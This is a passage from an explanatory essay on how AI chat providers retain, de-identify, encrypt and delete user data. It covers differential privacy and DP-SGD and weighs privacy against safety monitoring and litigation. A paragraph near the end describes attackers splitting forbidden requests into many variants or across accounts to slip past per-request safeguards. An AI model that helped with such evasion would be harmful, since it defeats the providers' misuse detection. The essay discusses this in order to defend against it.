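None of the three sets of retention terms has a separate period for embeddings, so the embedding of her message presumably falls under the general rules. OpenAI's terms for developers are more specific. By default, OpenAI logs requests to its encoder for up to 30 days and stores nothing else from them. If a developer puts embeddings in an OpenAI vector store, OpenAI removes them 30 days after the developer deletes them. So if the driver typed her question into a small health app that uses OpenAI's encoder, OpenAI's 30 days would apply to the logged request, while the embedding would stay for as long as the app's developer kept it.

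### Four common promises

Stored data can become identifying when it can be linked to new data, when tools improve, or when someone else obtains it. Each change makes the usual retention promises fail in a different way.

A company that promises to store only embeddings is relying mainly on attackers' tools staying poor, and these tools have improved quickly. Attackers can now translate vectors from an unknown encoder and remove much of the noise that a company added. The promise can also fail without any new method, because a user may post a question she asked the system under her own name, or somebody who has the encoder and a list of guesses may get the vectors.

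Removing names doesn't protect the driver, because her message never contained any. Any of the three changes can still make her identifiable: the newspaper report on her walk, a sale of the log to the bus company, or an agent that searches for people from ordinary details. Such an agent often succeeds even after software also masks places and organisations.

"We keep only de-identified data" can describe very different practices, and a reader can't tell which one a company follows. One company may replace the driver's name with a code, while another may rewrite her message as "Can someone with a muscle condition keep working?" The rewritten message fits so many people that it would probably remain non-identifying after all three changes, but any one of them would make the coded version identifying. A promise not to re-identify the data adds some protection while the company honors it, but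 it doesn't bind a thief and may not bind a buyer.

A promise to delete data after a fixed number of days is stronger, because new linking data and better tools can't identify anyone from a record that no longer exists. Deletion also limits what a single theft exposes. Someone who copies all the logs on one day gets 30 days of chats if the company deletes after 30 days, and about 18 times as many if it waits 18 months.

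The main threat to this promise is that someone else gets the data, or a right to it, before the deadline. A court can also postpone the deadline. If a ChatGPT user deleted a chat on May 1, 2025, OpenAI should have erased it by the end of the month. But a May 13 order in the *New York Times* case required OpenAI to keep such chats, and OpenAI says this duty ended only on September 26. A sale is another risk because OpenAI's privacy policies allow it to show personal data to a possible buyer and to transfer it in a bankruptcy. Even when the company meets the deadline, the promise covers only the traces listed in it.

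### A limit that holds whatever data appears later

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Take a data set D and a second one, D′, that is the same except that it lacks one person's data. A randomised computation M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

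P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0 the person's data makes no difference at all, and the output is useless. A larger ε allows the output to depend more on each person.

For example, the chatbot company might publish how many people in Harnwick asked about stiff-person syndrome. The true number is 1 if the data includes the driver's message and 0 if it doesn't. The company adds to it a random number x, whose probability is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

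Suppose the published figure is 2.3. If the true count is 1, the noise was 1.3, and if it is 0, the noise was 2.3. Noise of 1.3 is e^(2.3 − 1.3) = e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as noise of 2.3. No published figure is more than e times as likely under one count as under the other. Somebody who reads 2.3 therefore has only slightly more reason than before to think that the driver is in the data.

Two years later the newspaper reports that a Harnwick driver has the illness. That report may sharply raise the reader's suspicion, but the published figure still can't multiply the odds by more than 2.7, because the limit applies whatever the reader already knows. The same limit applies to anyone who later obtains the figure, and better tools can't exceed it because no calculation can extract information the figure doesn't contain. None of the other measures that let a company publish something about its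 users comes with this kind of guarantee.

The limit on a person's belief follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds ≤ e^ε × old odds

If somebody thinks there is a 1% chance that the driver is in the data, the odds are 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 0.0275, a probability of 0.0275/1.0275, or about 2.7%.

| ε | The odds can grow by a factor of at most | A 1% belief can rise to at most |
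|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 96.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

When a company publishes more than one result from the same data, the limits multiply, so the values of ε add up. Ten releases at ε = 1 have a total ε of 10, which allows an attacker's 1% belief to rise to at most 99.6%. Most attackers wouldn't reach that, but a guarantee that allows near certainty gives almost no protection. If the company published the Harnwick count ten times with fresh noise, a reader could average the figures and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.45, which is usually small enough to distinguish 0 from 1.

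A company that wants a total ε of 1 over ten releases has to use ε = 0.1 for each, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. That noise hardly matters for a count of 40,000, but it makes a count of 1 meaningless. A promise to use differential privacy therefore means little unless the company also states the total ε over all releases and how much data it counts as one person's.

Differential privacy also doesn't protect anyone from facts that are true of a whole group. If a study finds that most Harnwick drivers have back trouble, an insurer could raise a driver's premium, even though the finding would have been the same without her data. The protection also covers only the published result. The company still has the raw logs, and a thief or a court can get them unaltered.

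### Language models trained with differential privacy

Companies can train a language model with this guarantee by limiting how much each training example changes the weights. At every step, the training program works out the change that each example in a small batch would make, shrinks any change larger than a set size, sums the changes and adds random noise. The method, called DP-SGD, normally satisfies a slightly weaker definition with a second number, δ (delta), which is roughly a tiny probability that the limit fails.

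Because the limit applies to the weights, it still holds after a company publishes them. Further training restored memorized books in ordinary models, but it can't make a model trained this way exceed its limit unless the new training data contains the same information. Approximate unlearning doesn't give that assurance.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that it had trained from the start with differential privacy, at an ε of at most 2. Google gave it the beginnings of passages from its training data and detected no memorization. However, Google judged its quality roughly level with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The quality loss for a model the size of today's leading chatbots is hard to predict, because VaultGemma was small and DP-SGD, the differentially private training method, needs larger batches and more computation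 than normal training.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is far longer than the driver's message. If she sent the message once, the model would hardly depend on it. But if she discussed her illness in a hundred chats, those chats would be spread across many sequences, and the guarantee for her as a person would be much weaker.

Zhao and colleagues also tested DP-SGD in a setting that takes less computation. They started from finished models with 4 and 20 billion parameters and trained only small added parts on their invented patient records, with ε = 8. These models leaked much less about the made-up drugs than models given ordinary further training, even when a record occurred 64 times. They also learned less about medical records than models trained with most of the other methods.

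The table shows that ε = 8 allows a 1% belief to rise to 96.8%, so the formal guarantee was weak even for a single record. It applied to each copy separately, and for 64 copies the values add up to 512, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. The low leakage is therefore an experimental result, and a stronger attack might find more. The main alternative that Zhao and colleagues tested, in which a language model replaces rare details with false ones before training, also has only experimental support. It gave a better balance between leakage and quality than DP-SGD, but nobody can prove a limit on what it misses. One advantage over hiding details inside a model is that no later method can extract a detail that was never in the training data.

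### The other measures and their costs

The surest protection is not to store the message. Some of OpenAI's business customers have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep what they send or what the model answers, with some exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it says it must report by law. To speed up repeated requests, it may also keep encrypted numbers that a model computed while reading the text, for up to 24 hours. Because conversations aren't stored, customers can't return to them on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI can't review them later for misuse.

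Short retention costs less, but a company that erases data quickly can't undo mistakes. Google says the two months it usually takes to delete data often include up to a month in which it can restore anything removed by accident. Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, which shows that a much shorter period can work for a chatbot, at least when users don't expect to return to the conversation.

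Publishing only totals can still reveal facts about one person, because totals can be subtracted from one another. Suppose a company reports that 212 people in a region asked about rare nerve diseases, and in another table that 211 of them don't drive for a living. Subtracting one from the other reveals that exactly one driver asked. A rule against publishing groups smaller than ten wouldn't prevent this, because both totals are far above ten. The risk grows over time, since someone else might publish the second table years later. Adding noise in the way differential privacy requires protects against this, but it makes the figures less accurate and limits how many the company can publish.

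Destroying an encryption key, the method proposed for deleted vectors, also works for ordinary records. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that Google Cloud used this method, called "cryptographic erasure", alongside ordinary deletion.

Once the key is destroyed, none of the three changes can make the records readable again, unless somebody breaks the encryption or has already made a readable copy. The method doesn't help with model weights, though. The company also has to set it up before the driver asks for deletion, then manage a separate key for each of its millions of users, and it permanently loses a user's data if it destroys that user's key by mistake.

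Access limits leave the data intact and restrict who can read it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default none of the company's staff can read the business conversations it retains for its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged ones, and a log they can't alter records every access. In the *New York Times* case, the court's protective order played a similar role. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, a former government privacy lawyer, said he couldn't imagine the lawyers trying to re-identify anyone.

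Kriger is probably right about those lawyers, but the protection depends on the data staying with them. Access limits protect against better tools and new linking data only because people with permission aren't supposed to use either to identify anyone. A theft ends that protection, and after a sale the new owner decides whether to keep the limits.

A company that keeps supposedly anonymous data could also test it once a year by giving the newest agents a sample of the records and counting how many people they name. Testers need to know the right answers, so the sample should include records from volunteers who have agreed to the search. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost $1 to $4 per person, so at that rate a test of 3,000 records would cost $3,000 to $12,000.

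Even if the agents name nobody in 3,000 records, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. In a collection the size of the 20 million ChatGPT logs, that would be 20,000 conversations. Volunteers may also differ from the people who most want to stay anonymous. The test produces a list of names that the company has to protect or destroy, and a bad result helps only with data that the company can still delete, which excludes anything it has already published.

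Testing is easier for models, because the company can plant invented records, as Zhao and colleagues did with made-up drugs, and check whether the trained model has retained them. The researchers also used a language model to rate the privacy of the training data, and its ratings agreed closely with the leakage they measured afterwards (rank correlation 0.89). Its ratings of the data's quality didn't predict how capable the models became, so a company would still have to train a model to find out how much the protection reduced its capability.

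### Reasons to keep the data

Safety monitoring is the best argument against deleting everything immediately, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, or spread the steps of a cyberattack over several accounts. A company that checks each request and then discards it would miss these patterns. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days for its most capable models, including for customers who previously had zero retention.

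Finding attackers by their pattern of requests conflicts with de-identification, because the company has to know which requests came from the same account, perhaps over weeks. AOL's user numbers linked each person's searches in the same way, which made the users easier to identify. Removing account numbers would protect users but also hide the attackers. Short retention and strict access limits suit this purpose better than removing identifiers.

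Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) describes a system that lets a customer, such as a bank, store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the logs and sends any warnings to the bank's staff. The bank pays for the storage, and has to do the human review if it doesn't want Anthropic's employees involved. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. The system doesn't make the data anonymous, but a theft from Anthropic wouldn't expose those logs.

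Courts also need records. OpenAI argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, which was a strong objection on behalf of users who had nothing to do with the case. But families have also sued Character.AI, accusing it of psychologically abusing teenagers, and the chats may be the best evidence they have. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg that he expects demands for chat records in such suits. A company that erased everything after a day would protect itself as well as its users. OpenAI keeps a record of each erasure request to show that it complied.

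Researchers need old data too. Much of the evidence about re-identification comes from the AOL and Netflix files, which nobody could have studied if every copy had been erased. Many users also want a chatbot to remember them. The driver, for example, might be glad not to explain her illness again each time she asks about work.

Kriger replies that a company worried about privacy could collect less data. That seems right for data a company keeps in case it becomes useful, but it doesn't answer the safety argument, which requires some retention. The safety argument supports retention for about 30 days with strictly limited access. It doesn't support keeping de-identified copies of ordinary chats for five years to train models. To justify that, companies have to rely on the value of better models and on the user's permission.

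The strongest protections are also mostly for organisations. Banks can negotiate zero retention or hold their own logs, while people with free accounts get the standard terms. The driver could have turned off training and used a temporary chat, but only if she had thought of it before typing her question. Google normally keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and OpenAI for up to 30 days.
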